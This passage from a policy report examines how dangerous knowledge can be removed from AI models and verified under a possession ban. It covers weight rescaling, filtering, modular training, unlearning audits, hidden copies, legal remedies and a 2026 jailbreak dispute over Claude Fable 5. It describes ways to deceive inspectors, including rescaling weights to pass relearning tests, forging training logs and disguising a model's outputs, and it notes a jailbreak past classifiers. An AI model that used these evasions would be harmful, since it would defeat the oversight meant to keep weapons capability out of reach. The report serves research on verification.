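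The reason is that the same calculation can be written with different numbers. Imagine a model with only two weights, a and b, whose output is a × b. If both weights are 1, the output is 1. If a is 8 and b is 1/8, the output is also 1, and nobody could tell the two versions apart by using them. In training, however, the software changes each weight separately, in proportion to its effect on the output. Raising a has an effect proportional to b, and raising b has an effect proportional to a. One small training step therefore changes the output by roughly

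η × s × (a² + b²),

where η is the learning rate and s is how strongly the loss depends on the output. The part in brackets is 2 for the first version and about 64 for the second. From the same example, at the same learning rate, the second version learns about 32 times as much.

Language models contain pairs of weights like this. To calculate how much one word should affect the reading of another, a model multiplies numbers from two tables, called queries and keys. Multiplying the whole query table by 8 and dividing the whole key table by 8 leaves every answer unchanged, apart from tiny rounding errors, but can make the model learn faster or slower. The change takes one pass through the two tables and requires no training. SpecDef, an earlier defence from a team that Rosati also led, likewise slows training by changing weights in a way that leaves the model's answers the same.

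Rosati and colleagues rescaled two of the published Deep Ignorance models, one unfiltered and one strongly filtered. They then fine-tuned them on 1,172 WMDP biology questions for 293 steps and tested them on 100 other questions. The table shows the scores, in per cent, over three runs.

| Model | Steps to reach 60% on the training questions (median) | Final score on the training questions | Final score on the other questions |
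|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as published | 125 | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 225 | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| Filtered, as published | 150 | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 125 | 69.3 | 54.0 |

As published, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered one, as O'Brien and colleagues would expect. After rescaling, the filtered model learned the training questions as fast as the unfiltered one. When the unfiltered model was slowed, it appeared to contain less hazardous knowledge than the published filtered model, even though it had been trained on all the hazardous material.

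Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance of the Deep Ignorance models is an artefact of how their weights are written, and that filtering may offer little or no protection. Their experiment doesn't establish that much. It lasted 293 steps, compared with about 10,000 in the original attack, and used one test, one learning rate and the simplest kind of training software. The three runs differed only in the order of the questions. On the 100 other questions, the rescaled filtered model still scored six points lower than the unfiltered one, a difference of only six questions. The fairest comparison is also missing, because the team didn't try to speed up the unfiltered model, as an attacker presumably would.

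It is also unclear what the models learned. The original attack used scientific papers, but this one used the test's own questions, including those that O'Brien and colleagues had discarded as too easy to guess. A model trained on these questions may partly learn how to take the test. The filtered model, as published, finished at 45.3%, about what one would score by always picking the longest answer. O'Brien's post on the limits of filtering does not discuss the rescaling experiment.

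The narrower claim is much better supported. Rosati and colleagues also rescaled a very small language model after unlearning, and in a single run it regained the removed ability in 25 steps instead of 280. The slowed unfiltered model is more worrying for a ban, because a holder could rescale a model that still had its dangerous knowledge so that it did badly on a relearning test, then reverse the change afterwards.

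The same paper contains a proof that a model can meet Deeb and Roger's strict definition of removal and still relearn almost instantly. That definition requires that the weights reveal nothing about the right answer. Suppose the input x is either 1 or −1, the right answer is always x, and the model's output is a × x. If a is zero, the output is always zero and reveals nothing. A single training step at a learning rate of 1 moves a to 1, and every answer is then correct. But this task has a simple rule that can be learned from one example. The genetic sequence of a virus has no such rule, so someone who wanted to teach it to a filtered model would still have to supply the sequence.

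### Detachable modules

Filtering also depends on accurate labels. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out that labelling is expensive at scale and that larger models learn more from each document. A few hazardous documents that slip through might be enough to teach a large model something dangerous. The paper builds on gradient routing, which confines what a model learns from certain text to a chosen part of its weights so that the developer can then remove that part.

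Researchers at the company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, developed a version called GRAM. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe how it adds several small modules to each layer of a model before training begins, one for each dangerous subject. If x is the input to the layer's main processing unit, the output is

core(x) + m₁ × E₁(x) + m₂ × E₂(x) + …,

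where core is the general part, each E is a module, and each m is 1 if that module is switched on and 0 if it is off.

The general weights learn from general text as usual. When the model trains on a virology paper, it uses both the general weights and the virology module to predict the next word. The module learns from every batch of virology text, but the general weights learn from only some of those batches. Most of the virology knowledge should therefore collect in the module, which the developer can delete after training.

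In the most realistic test, researchers trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, computer security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as filtering did, with little loss elsewhere. They then fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens of the missing subject. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while a model treated with the unlearning method MaxEnt returned almost to the level of a model trained on all the data.

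GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half of the data. A filter lets unlabelled virology papers through as if they were general text. With GRAM, the researchers left all the modules switched on for unlabelled text, and the relevant module still learned most from it. Roland and colleagues also tested GRAM at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and it performed about as well as filtering at every size. On the removed subject, the larger models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size but still did better than the smaller models.

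An attack using half a million tokens is small, and the researchers expect a larger one to partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model. In the 800-million-weight test, the general weights learned from about half of the dangerous batches, so deleting a module doesn't erase everything those texts taught. The team also measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help anyone carry out a task. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary. The company has not used GRAM in any production model and is unsure whether it will. It adds that the entanglement of dangerous and general knowledge, already a problem for unlearning, may also make this method fail.

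Anthropic wants modules so it can leave them on for trusted users, such as a vetted biosecurity laboratory. A possession ban would rule this out, just as it would rule out keeping an original model for approved users. The holder would have to delete every copy of the module, since one that is only switched off is trivial to switch on again.

### Replacement

Filtering training data does not change a model that already exists. To use this method, the company in the example would have to train a second model on filtered data and delete the first. In the terms of the weapons treaties, this is replacement rather than conversion, as when an owner demolishes a weapons plant and builds an ordinary factory. The filtering would cost little, but the company would have to pay for pre-training again.

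Starting from a snapshot saved during the original training would save the company little, because those snapshots have already been trained on the unfiltered data. Glarou and Jaggi got more resistance when they began suppression 60% of the way through pre-training, but those models had been trained only on filtered text up to that point. When they tried suppression without any filtering, on their smallest model, it still helped, but the model lost more general ability for the same resistance.

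Using the old model to write training text for the new one would also be risky. Kaunismaa and colleagues found in 2026 that other models can learn dangerous capabilities from the outputs of safeguarded models. The company would have to filter the old model's text at least as carefully as text from the web.

GRAM could make true conversion possible. If a company trained a model with a virology module, it could delete that module when a ban took effect and keep the rest of the model in service. But it can't add modules after training, so it would have to guess correctly beforehand which subjects a future treaty would cover. No leading model is known to have been trained with such modules.

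Under a treaty, filtered training would mainly be a way to replace existing models with safer ones, and perhaps to set a standard for judging altered models. Training the replacements would take time. If the ban required the old model to be deleted before the new one was ready, the doctors and programmers would have neither in the meantime.

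## Could inspectors tell that a capability is gone?

Whether a holder alters its old model or trains a replacement, other states will want to check the result. Inspectors can sample a converted chemical plant for residues, but they can't check a model's weights in the same way. The weights are billions of numbers, and nobody knows what pattern any remaining knowledge of virology would make in them.

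Inspectors would have to establish three things: that the model they are inspecting is the one the holder declared, that the holder ran the removal procedure on it, and that the dangerous capability is absent and hard to restore. Any of these can be true while the others are false. For example, a holder could honestly run a procedure that doesn't work.

### Identifying the model

Identity is the easiest of the three to check. Software can compute a short string of characters, called a hash, from a weights file, and the hash changes if even one weight changes. Inspectors can record the hash when they test the model and compare it later with the hash of the model in service. If the two match, the files are the same.

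Inspectors could put their test questions to the model in service and check whether it gives the same answers as before, but a matching hash is better evidence that it is the model they tested. Rosati and colleagues' rescaled models gave the same answers as the originals but relearned at different speeds, and their hashes would have differed from the originals'.

But a hash doesn't show where a file came from. A company could present a weaker model as the banned one, remove what little the weaker model knew, and keep the banned model. Scher and Thiergart suggest tying a model to its history by re-running parts of its recorded training and comparing the hash of the resulting weights with the hash of the model in use. They also describe signed records of every version, which might show that one model was made by slightly changing another. A company that regularly updates its model with new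 medical literature would need to add an entry to these records each time, since every update changes the hash.

### Why weights can't prove unlearning

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that inspectors can't use a model's weights to confirm a company's claim that it retrained the model without certain documents, because training on different data can produce the same weights.

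The reason lies in how training software averages. At each step it takes a batch of examples, works out the gradient for each one (the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest) and computes

new weights = old weights − η × average gradient of the batch,

where η is the learning rate. Only the average affects the weights, so two batches with the same average gradient produce the same step. Large batches drawn from the same source tend to have similar averages. If b is the number of examples in a batch and σ² measures how much individual gradients vary, the probability that a batch's average lies at least a distance ε from the overall average is at most

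σ² / (b × ε²).

Making the batch ten times larger cuts this limit to a tenth. With large enough batches, someone could replace a batch that contains an unwanted document with one that doesn't and get almost the same weights.

Thudi and colleagues compare this to a castle built from toy bricks lent by several friends. One friend asks for a brick back, but another has lent an identical brick that is still in the box. The same castle could have been built with the other friend's brick instead, and nobody can tell by looking at it which of the two was used.

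Researchers tested the idea on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. For training steps that had used a particular image, they searched for batches without that image that would produce the same change to the weights. With 1,000 images per batch, the resulting weights differed from those produced by the real batches by a distance of only about one millionth.

The company could also give inspectors a log containing saved versions of the weights and the training batches used between them. Inspectors would repeat some of the steps and check that they reached the next saved version, within a small tolerance. Researchers designed such logs to help a model's owner prove that a thief hadn't trained it. A thief who has only the final weights would have to invent the whole history, but a company trying to deceive inspectors already has the true history and would only need to change the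 entries that mention the unwanted documents.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a procedure. A company can show that it ran a particular procedure designed for outsiders to check, but it can't prove unlearning from the finished weights or a log alone.

This conclusion is a bigger problem for privacy law than for a possession ban. The proof assumes that the original and replacement data come from the same source, and images of a handwritten seven are much alike. To disguise training on thousands of virology papers, a company would need harmless documents that changed the weights in the same way, which would probably be much harder to find. The ban also concerns what the model can do, so even if harmless text produced exactly the same dangerous model, the company couldn't keep it.

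Inspectors need evidence about the procedure mainly because they can't test a model in every possible way. Knowing how the company made the model gives them some assurance about abilities their tests might miss. This matters most for a replacement trained on filtered data, because the company's case depends on what it left out of the training data.

### Proofs of unlearning

Later work has partly restored the value of training logs. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, compared the errors that false entries leave with those that arise innocently. Repeating an honest training step can give slightly different weights, because computers round their results and different hardware may add numbers in a different order. Existing forgery methods often left errors several orders of magnitude larger, so inspectors who set their tolerance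 at the level of ordinary hardware noise would catch these forgeries.

A stricter check would use the original hardware and software and allow no error. Suliman and colleagues think this is often impractical, but a treaty could require a company to keep the machines until inspectors had finished. Suliman and colleagues also suspect that finding a valid false batch with exactly the right gradient may be computationally infeasible, even for simple models, though they haven't proved it.

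Exact arithmetic still doesn't guarantee honest unlearning. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that a dishonest provider can pass both main kinds of check, planting test data and repeating training steps, while its model retains information it was supposed to lose. Inspectors would therefore also have to control how the company chooses its training data. Thudi and colleagues had already said that checking the computation wouldn't be enough without some restriction on the data's source.

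Cryptographic proofs could let inspectors check unlearning without repeating the computation. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes a system in which the provider proves mathematically that it carried out a training or unlearning step correctly. A linked series of hashes shows that the deleted data has not re-entered the training set since the request. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which can establish a claim without revealing the private information behind it, and aims to resist forged records. A company might be more willing to provide such proofs than to let inspectors read its training data.

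Even a perfect proof shows only that the company ran the procedure, which may be a poor one. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) developed a test of the procedure itself. They repeatedly train a model on batches of data chosen at random from a pool, then unlearn those batches. The model never sees the rest of the pool. An auditor examines the finished model and guesses which batches it was trained on. If the unlearning worked, the auditor should do little better than chance.

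The researchers use the number of correct guesses to calculate a minimum for ε, which measures how far unlearning differs from retraining. This minimum often exceeded 50 or 60 for methods without a formal guarantee, including gradient ascent. An ε of 50 means that some outcomes are about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely under one procedure as under the other. The minimums were very small for methods with formal guarantees, but this doesn't prove the guarantees, because a better auditor might guess more accurately.

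The experiments used small collections of images and Shakespeare's text. The audit requires many rounds of training and unlearning, so nobody could afford to run it on a leading model. A treaty body could use it on small models to reject bad unlearning procedures before any company relied on them.

In a November 2024 survey written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, Scher and Thiergart list unlearning and filtering the training data as ways for countries to reduce dangerous capabilities. To check the unlearning, inspectors could re-run parts of the recorded computation in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak their secrets.

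Unlearning should be easier to verify than pre-training. RMU took only a few hundred rounds of training on three layers, so inspectors could probably repeat the whole procedure. But Scher and Thiergart call current unlearning techniques "insufficient" and warn that the approach may be intractable for advanced systems. They leave open whether unlearning must withstand fine-tuning, since that depends on the risk. Under a possession ban it must, because the holder has the weights and could fine-tune the model.

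### Low scores

If the procedure is unreliable, inspectors have to examine the model it produced. They would naturally start with a test like WMDP, but a low score is weak evidence that the capability is gone. Models treated with RMU scored low and then quickly recovered.

Even without fine-tuning, testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do. Scher and Thiergart mention several reasons, including limited time or access and undiscovered techniques. A holder can also make a model hide what it has learned. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) deceived output-based checks about 97% of the time in experiments with image classifiers.

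Zhou and colleagues propose comparing the activations of the original and altered models instead. Their check uses four measurements, including how far an image's activations have moved and whether the images closest to it are still the same. The unlearning passes if at least two measurements have changed more for the images the model was meant to forget than for those it was meant to keep. The check correctly distinguished honest from dishonest unlearning in 98.9% of cases when the model had to forget a whole category and 94.9% when it had to forget individual images. It rejected more than 99% of the deceptive models.

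A check like this would catch a company that had only disguised its model's answers, but it wouldn't show that the capability was hard to restore. RMU drastically changes the activations for hazardous text while largely preserving those for other text, so an RMU-treated language model would probably pass, even though its capability is easy to restore.

### Attempted restoration

Inspectors would therefore have to try to restore the capability themselves. They could first fine-tune a copy of the model on harmless text, then use Deeb and Roger's method of training it on some hazardous facts and testing it on others. They would also need to try several learning rates, and to rescale the weights in case the company had slowed the model's learning.

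If inspectors retrained the model and its old score returned after 50 steps, they would have proved that the capability can be restored in 50 steps or fewer, whatever the company had certified. If the score were still low after 10,000 steps, they would know only that their own methods needed more than 10,000. Someone with better data or a better method might need only 100.

If inspectors try to recover the capability and fail, they have shown only that recovering it by the methods they tried takes more effort than they spent. The company may well know better methods, and its engineers can keep experimenting long after the inspectors leave. A treaty would have to specify how much time and computing power inspectors should spend before they accept a failure as sufficient evidence that the capability is gone.

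The lower bound may also go out of date. RMU's inventors and the team that reversed it both published in 2024, so a certificate based on the inventors' tests would have been no longer valid within a year. A treaty body would need to repeat its inspections as new methods appeared, even if the company hadn't changed its model. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that testers have drawn out the full capability of sufficiently advanced systems.

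If a restoration test brings the capability back, inspectors have made a copy of the banned model. They need to run the test in a place from which neither they nor the company can take the copy, and they have to delete it afterwards.

### Testing secret weights

A company won't want foreign inspectors to copy its weights. The inspectors won't want to reveal their test questions, because the company could then train its model to fail them. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a chip that keeps code and data hidden even from the computer's owner, could address both concerns.

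The two sides would first agree on the code that runs the test. The company would then load the weights and the inspectors would load their questions, both encrypted. Inside the protected area, the chip would decrypt them, run the test and release only the score. It could also compute a hash of the weights and sign it with a secret key stored in the chip, so inspectors could later confirm that the model in service was the one they had tested.

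In their 2024 survey, Scher and Thiergart called this approach mostly solved in principle but doubted that existing hardware was secure enough. The version on NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, worked only with a single chip at the time, and NVIDIA hadn't designed it to resist advanced physical attacks. That is a serious weakness under a treaty, because the chips might be in the company's own building and a state might help the company break them open. Scher and Thiergart estimated that secure testing of this kind was one to four years away.

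Trying to restore a capability is harder to do inside a TEE than asking a fixed list of questions. Inspectors would want to look at one result before choosing the next attack, but the company would have to approve the code for each new attack. Scher and Thiergart suggest that for this kind of testing it may be better to send human inspectors to a data centre both sides trust. They also imagine an AI system that two countries build together to carry out the tests and report only its findings. The countries would have to trust that system, and it would have to be able to find what human experts would find.

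### Dangerous test material

To check whether a model can help with a biological weapon, inspectors need to know what such help would look like. Li and colleagues judged some of their test questions too sensitive to publish. A thorough test of whether the capability can be restored would need even more dangerous material, including documents from which a model could relearn the subject.

Collecting these documents in one place is itself risky. Anyone who reads the list learns which papers matter among the many thousands on ordinary biology, and an international inspectorate employs people from many countries. Scher and Thiergart raise a similar concern about data filtering, which would require countries to define the dangerous knowledge first and might spread it in the process.

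Inspectors could limit the risk by starting with attacks that need no hazardous text. If training on harmless articles restores the model's score, they can reject the claim that the capability is gone without training on any dangerous papers, though they still need test questions to measure the score. They would need the dangerous papers only for models that passed these first tests, which on present evidence would be mostly models trained on filtered data. A TEE could keep the papers encrypted, but it would then have to protect the weapons knowledge as well as the company's secrets.

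A treaty might require the company to delete its forget set along with the original model, but inspectors need both for some of their checks. Zhou and colleagues' method compares the original and unlearned models on the forget set, and anyone repeating the unlearning must start from the original weights. The company would therefore have to keep the banned model and the forget set until the inspectors had finished. If inspectors wanted to repeat such checks years later, somebody would have to store both until then.

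### Hidden copies

Inspectors can run all these tests only on a model the company has chosen to show them. If the company has kept a copy of the original, it can pass every inspection and still have the banned capability. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes the general point that a verification regime is only as robust as its weakest part.

Inspectors can watch the company erase a file, but this shows only that the file is gone from that machine. At two bytes per weight, a model the size of Llama 3 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Checks on the company's public service wouldn't reveal a copy used only in private.

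Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem with undeclared sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the system for checking that states didn't divert civilian nuclear material originally concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Governments strengthened the system because Iraq had come close to developing nuclear weapons despite the inspections.

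Inspectors now also receive tips from national intelligence agencies, and they can more easily investigate suspicious sites in states that have accepted the stronger rules. Baker knows of no major failure of the strengthened system. The record is encouraging, but a stored file, unlike a secret nuclear plant, has no buildings or equipment that a satellite or a spy might notice.

Scher and Thiergart's most promising answer is to stop copies from spreading. If the weights never leave the data centre where the company trained the model, inspectors know where to look. The security would have to work against the company's own staff and the government of the country where the data centre is, and it would have to be in place before training began. For a model that already exists when a ban takes effect, the company may have made backups years earlier, and inspectors would have only its word that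 its list of them was complete.

Inspectors could also monitor chips, since a hidden copy is of little use until someone runs it. Scher and Thiergart think restrictions on chips might work, with great difficulty, if running the model took about 64 or more advanced AI chips. If it could run on ordinary consumer hardware, they think controlling all the suitable machines would probably be infeasible. Other governments might notice the economic effects of a powerful model, but a copy used for hacking or AI research could be much harder to spot.

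Inspectors may find it easier to question employees than to find hidden files. Scher and Thiergart recommend that inspectors interview employees in neutral places and that governments protect whistleblowers, for example with guarantees of asylum. These measures need no new technology and could begin within a year. An engineer can tell inspectors about a hidden drive that no test of the declared model would reveal. However, a small group could keep such a secret, and a state that wanted to cheat could choose people it trusted.

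A hidden copy of the original model would undermine a treaty requiring deletion as much as one allowing removal, so the risk of hidden copies alone isn't a reason to prefer deletion. But removal makes a hidden copy easier to use unnoticed. A company that has deleted its only large model has to explain why its chips are still busy. If it has kept an altered version, it has a legitimate reason to run a model of the same size on the same chips all day, and inspectors would have to make sure that it never switched to the original.

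## What have existing laws and orders on AI models accepted as a remedy?

Some regulators have ordered companies to delete AI models, while others have let companies keep them with better safeguards. The remedy has depended mostly on whether the problem was how the company had built the model or what people could do with it. None of these regulators was enforcing a possession ban on dangerous capabilities.

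### Models built on the wrong data

The clearest deletion orders come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Everalbum used customers' photos from its storage app, Ever, to develop face recognition software, which it sold to other businesses under a different name. According to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, the FTC alleged that Everalbum had deceived users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. The company settled in 2021 without admitting or denying the allegations.

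The Federal Trade Commission's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to delete or destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users. The company could not keep a model by showing that the photos had hardly affected it. Unlearning the photos would not have been enough either, at least on this wording, because the model would still have been developed partly with them.

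The FTC's order still allowed Everalbum to train a new face recognition model on customers' photos if it first told them clearly what it planned to do and got their express consent. The new model could be as good at recognising faces as the old one. The FTC wanted to stop the company from profiting from data it had obtained wrongly. Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the deletion requirement an "important course correction" to earlier settlements. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* traces the idea to a 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had gathered information through a Facebook app.

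In 2022 the government used the same remedy against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, alleging that its Kurbo app had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' permission. WW paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms derived from the data. In 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using a face recognition system that wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves. Rite Aid had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and direct outside companies to do the same. The settlement also barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years, since it could otherwise have bought another system.

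To confirm the deletion, Everalbum had to send the Federal Trade Commission a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC could also require further sworn reports and records within ten days of a request, interview employees who agreed to talk, and send staff posing as customers. According to the law firm Weil, the order later became final. It runs for at least 20 years, although some of its duties end sooner. Despite these powers, the FTC relied mainly on the company's sworn word that no copies remained.

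The order also allowed Everalbum to keep material that a court, a government agency or another law required it to keep, for instance as evidence in a lawsuit. The company had to describe what it was keeping and why, and, within 30 days after that requirement ended, swear that it had deleted the material. Treaty inspectors would need a similar exception, because some of their checks require the original model and the forget set.

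In *Forget Me Not?* (2026), legal scholars Hutson, Whitney and Conrad propose matching the remedy to the harm, with targeted unlearning for lesser violations and deletion of the whole model for graver ones. They treat unlearning as a partial remedy, to be used alongside other protections, and warn against letting an incomplete technical fix replace accountability. Under their proposal, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be a strong candidate for deletion.

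European privacy authorities have more options than the FTC chose to use. The European Data Protection Board, which brings these authorities together, described these options in Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, issued in December 2024. If a developer has trained a model on personal data unlawfully, an authority can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If erasing only that part is not possible, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, as long as this is proportionate.

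The Opinion also describes a case where removal would help the holder. Suppose a developer trains a model unlawfully but anonymizes it before anyone uses it. If running the model then involves no personal data, EU privacy law does not apply to that use, and the earlier violation does not make it unlawful. The authority can still punish the developer for the training.

A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone could extract people's data from its weights or obtain it by asking the model questions. The authority must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. This is a much better standard for a possession ban than a test of the model's ordinary answers, because it covers what the holder could do with the weights. Current unlearning methods would have trouble meeting an equivalent standard for dangerous knowledge,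 since training one RMU-treated model on ten harmless examples restored most of that knowledge.

### Tools made for abuse

The existing law closest to a possession ban on a type of AI model is a new British offence concerning child sexual abuse (CSA) images. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, titled *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, makes it a crime to make, possess or supply a thing "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of, CSA images". The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The Act received royal assent on 29 April 2026, but in late August the official text still marked section 72 as "prospective", meaning it had not yet come into force.

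Possessing such a generator is an offence even if the person never runs it, but the definition covers only generators that someone made or adapted to produce illegal images. Many general image models could probably produce such images if a user defeated their safeguards. Possessing one should still be legal under this wording, because nobody made or adapted it for that purpose. If someone fine-tunes the same model on abuse images, the fine-tuned model is illegal to possess, while the original remains legal.

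A treaty that copied this British definition would not cover the model in the earlier example, because the company built it for general use and never adapted it to help with weapons. To cover it, negotiators would have to define a prohibited holding by what the model can do, which is much harder to establish than what somebody built it for.

The British offence also gives little reason to consider conversion. Even if a person caught with a generator argued that further training had changed it into something else, they would still have possessed it before the change. And a tool made to produce abuse images has few legitimate users, unlike a model that doctors and programmers rely on.

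The government can allow organisations to possess these generators for suitable purposes, such as testing what they can do to prevent crime. The intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator, also have defences. A possession ban on dangerous models would probably need a similar exception, since inspectors may recreate a banned model when they test whether its capability is gone. The same Act treats generators of intimate images of adults more leniently in at least one respect, because the offence in section 99, *Purported intimate image generators* (2026), concerns making or supplying them and its heading does not mention possession.

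From 2 December 2026, the European Union is due to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It is adding the ban to the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. The Act's existing prohibitions cover putting a system on the market, putting it into service or using it, not possessing it. A company that keeps a capable model in its laboratory without offering it to anyone is therefore in a different position from a British defendant with an illegal generator on a laptop.

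### Reducing risk under the EU AI Act

For most dangers a general-purpose model might pose, the AI Act requires companies to reduce the risk. If a model poses a "systemic risk", one that could seriously affect public health, security or society as a whole, its developer must assess and "mitigate" that risk. A draft of the accompanying code of practice listed help with biological weapons and offensive hacking among these risks. Under the Act, the company in the example could keep its model if it did enough to prevent misuse.

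Unlearning is one possible way to do this. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) identifies six uses for unlearning under the Act: improving accuracy, reducing bias, protecting confidential training data, undoing data poisoning (in which an attacker plants examples in the training data to make the model misbehave), limiting other harmful outputs, and complying with copyright law. The paper concludes that current methods fall short in each case, though not always by much.

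Accuracy is the easiest of the Act's requirements to meet through unlearning. If mislabelled X-rays make a medical system unreliable, its developer may only need to unlearn enough of them to reach the required accuracy, without proving that every trace is gone. Bias can be harder to fix. Unlearning only takes things away, so it cannot help if a system performs badly for some patients because the training data included too few people like them. Most current methods fail against data poisoning. The planted examples can look like ordinary ones, so the developer may not be able to find them all, and unlearning those it does find may damage the model.

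Limiting harmful outputs, including help with weapons, is the use closest to a possession ban. Marino and colleagues warn that a model may rebuild a dangerous answer from its remaining training data, and that much of this data also has good uses. They therefore consider formal guarantees difficult, if not impossible, in such cases.

Unlearning cannot cure some violations, even if it works perfectly. EU law lets copyright owners opt their works out of AI training. A developer that trains on those works anyway breaks the rule at that moment, and unlearning them later can only make the model less likely to reproduce them. Marino and colleagues take the same view of the AI Act's rules on training data quality for high-risk systems, which a developer must meet in the dataset itself. They ask legislators to clarify both points.

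Many privacy and copyright rules, like the Everalbum order, concern how a developer made a model, whereas a possession ban on a capability concerns what the model can do now. If a holder could fully remove the capability and delete every other copy of the model, the holder would no longer have anything the ban prohibits, whatever the model had been trained on. Unlearning is therefore better suited in principle to a possession ban than to those rules, though it is not yet good enough in practice.

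Marino and colleagues remain hopeful about unlearning and want legislators to endorse it explicitly as a way of complying. Their definition of unlearning excludes filters on a model's outputs because these leave the weights unchanged. They report that, at least for copyright, developers currently tend to rely on such filters and on instructions to the model, partly because unlearning is not yet good enough. In 2026, American officials accepted much the same kind of safeguard in a dispute over hacking.

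### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

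Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it. On 12 June officials called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at Anthropic told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed with a letter early that evening, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

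The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it, including its own employees in the United States. It threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report by Freifeld and Shepardson based on a copy of the letter, says Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The order neither required the company to delete or alter the weights nor forbade Americans to use the models.

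Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department had often sent companies private letters like this about exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called this one's breadth unprecedented. Export control experts told Reuters that companies usually provide AI models by remote access, which the export regulations do not cover, and questioned whether the department had the authority to issue the order.

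The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and how Anthropic had responded to it. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports the administration's account, given by David Sacks, a presidential technology adviser. He said the jailbreak had bypassed the guardrails separating the public model from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official accused the company of "recklessness". Another, quoted by the privacy association IAPP, called the export controls "a last resort".

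The administration's argument has some merit. Anthropic itself had considered the model too dangerous to release publicly without strong safeguards. If those safeguards could fail, the public version might give anyone abilities the company had meant to reserve for a few trusted organisations. If the government waited for proof of misuse, that proof might come only after a serious attack.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and had uncovered only minor vulnerabilities. Outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic thought that no developer could yet prevent jailbreaks completely, and that recalling a model over a narrow one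 would, if applied to everyone, essentially halt new model releases. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company's position.

Anthropic later found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could find the same flaws. In one case the Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had a stake in the outcome, but if its results are right, the demonstration gave users nothing they could not get elsewhere. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly compares a converted plant with an ordinary one. Anthropic's results do not answer Sacks's broader worry, because a better jailbreak might still unlock more of the underlying model's capabilities.

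The reason for the order was also unclear. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) attributed it to concern that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised this concern in their conversations about the jailbreak. If unauthorised access was the main danger, fixing Fable 5's safeguards would not have dealt with it.

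### How access returned

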